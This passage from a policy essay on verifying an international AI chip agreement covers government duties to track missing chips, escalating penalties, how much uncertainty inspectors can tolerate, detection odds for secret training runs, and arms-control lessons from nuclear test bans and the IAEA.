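A government could do much to reduce innocent gaps in its chip count, so the agreement should require it to try. The agreement could require each government to make unauthorized chip sales a crime, investigate each large loss within a set time, share the serial numbers of missing chips with other parties, and let inspectors question the last owner. These duties would make it harder for a government to blame missing chips on smuggling. Inspectors could also judge compliance without first proving that the government ran a secret program.

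Some governments would arrest a few minor brokers for show. Others would make few arrests because they lacked staff, and would need money and training instead of penalties. Inspectors could look at results such as how many missing chips the police recovered and whether losses fell. A government that had recovered most of its missing chips would deserve more patience than one that had never found any.

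If a government missed its deadlines, the consequences could increase in steps. Baker and colleagues list several, from requests for clarification to more intrusive inspections and, in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. Switching off declared clusters would stop anyone from using those chips for a violation, but it wouldn't affect the missing ones. It would serve mainly to put pressure on the government, and it would seriously harm an innocent country. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let the council require a state that had broken the agreement to give up AI hardware.

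### How much uncertainty is acceptable

No set of rules would remove all doubt. Arms-control negotiators have often argued that some doubt is acceptable if inspectors can detect serious cheating early enough for other states to respond. A small violation that inspectors miss may not matter, and a large one takes time to carry out, which gives inspectors a chance to detect it.

How much doubt to accept is partly a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a judgment about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and Daley writes that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the hardest kind to verify.

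For chips, the argument is strongest when a secret program would be slow. Suppose inspectors check every 90 days, and each check has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a secret program. They would have a 94 percent chance of catching a year-long training run, which would face four checks. A 100-day run might face only one, leaving a 50 percent chance of catching it. Monthly checks would raise that to about 88 percent.

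Inspectors who visit more often also learn more about a rival's laboratories and military computing. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty leads its rival to demand more access, which increases the fear. Counting chips causes less of this problem than checking what they compute, because an inspector can read a serial number without seeing any code. But a complete register would still show a rival where the chips are and how many the armed forces have.

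Late detection may be of very little use for AI. Inspectors who find a secret missile can still demand its destruction, but a trained model can be copied within minutes. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The argument for tolerating uncertainty also fails if a state has stolen a dangerous model and needs no training run.

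Other governments also have to be able to act on a warning. Baker found that the IAEA's older safeguards missed some facilities, but that the weapons programs behind them were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. However, other governments failed to prevent North Korea's first nuclear test, even though its false declaration had been exposed 14 years earlier.
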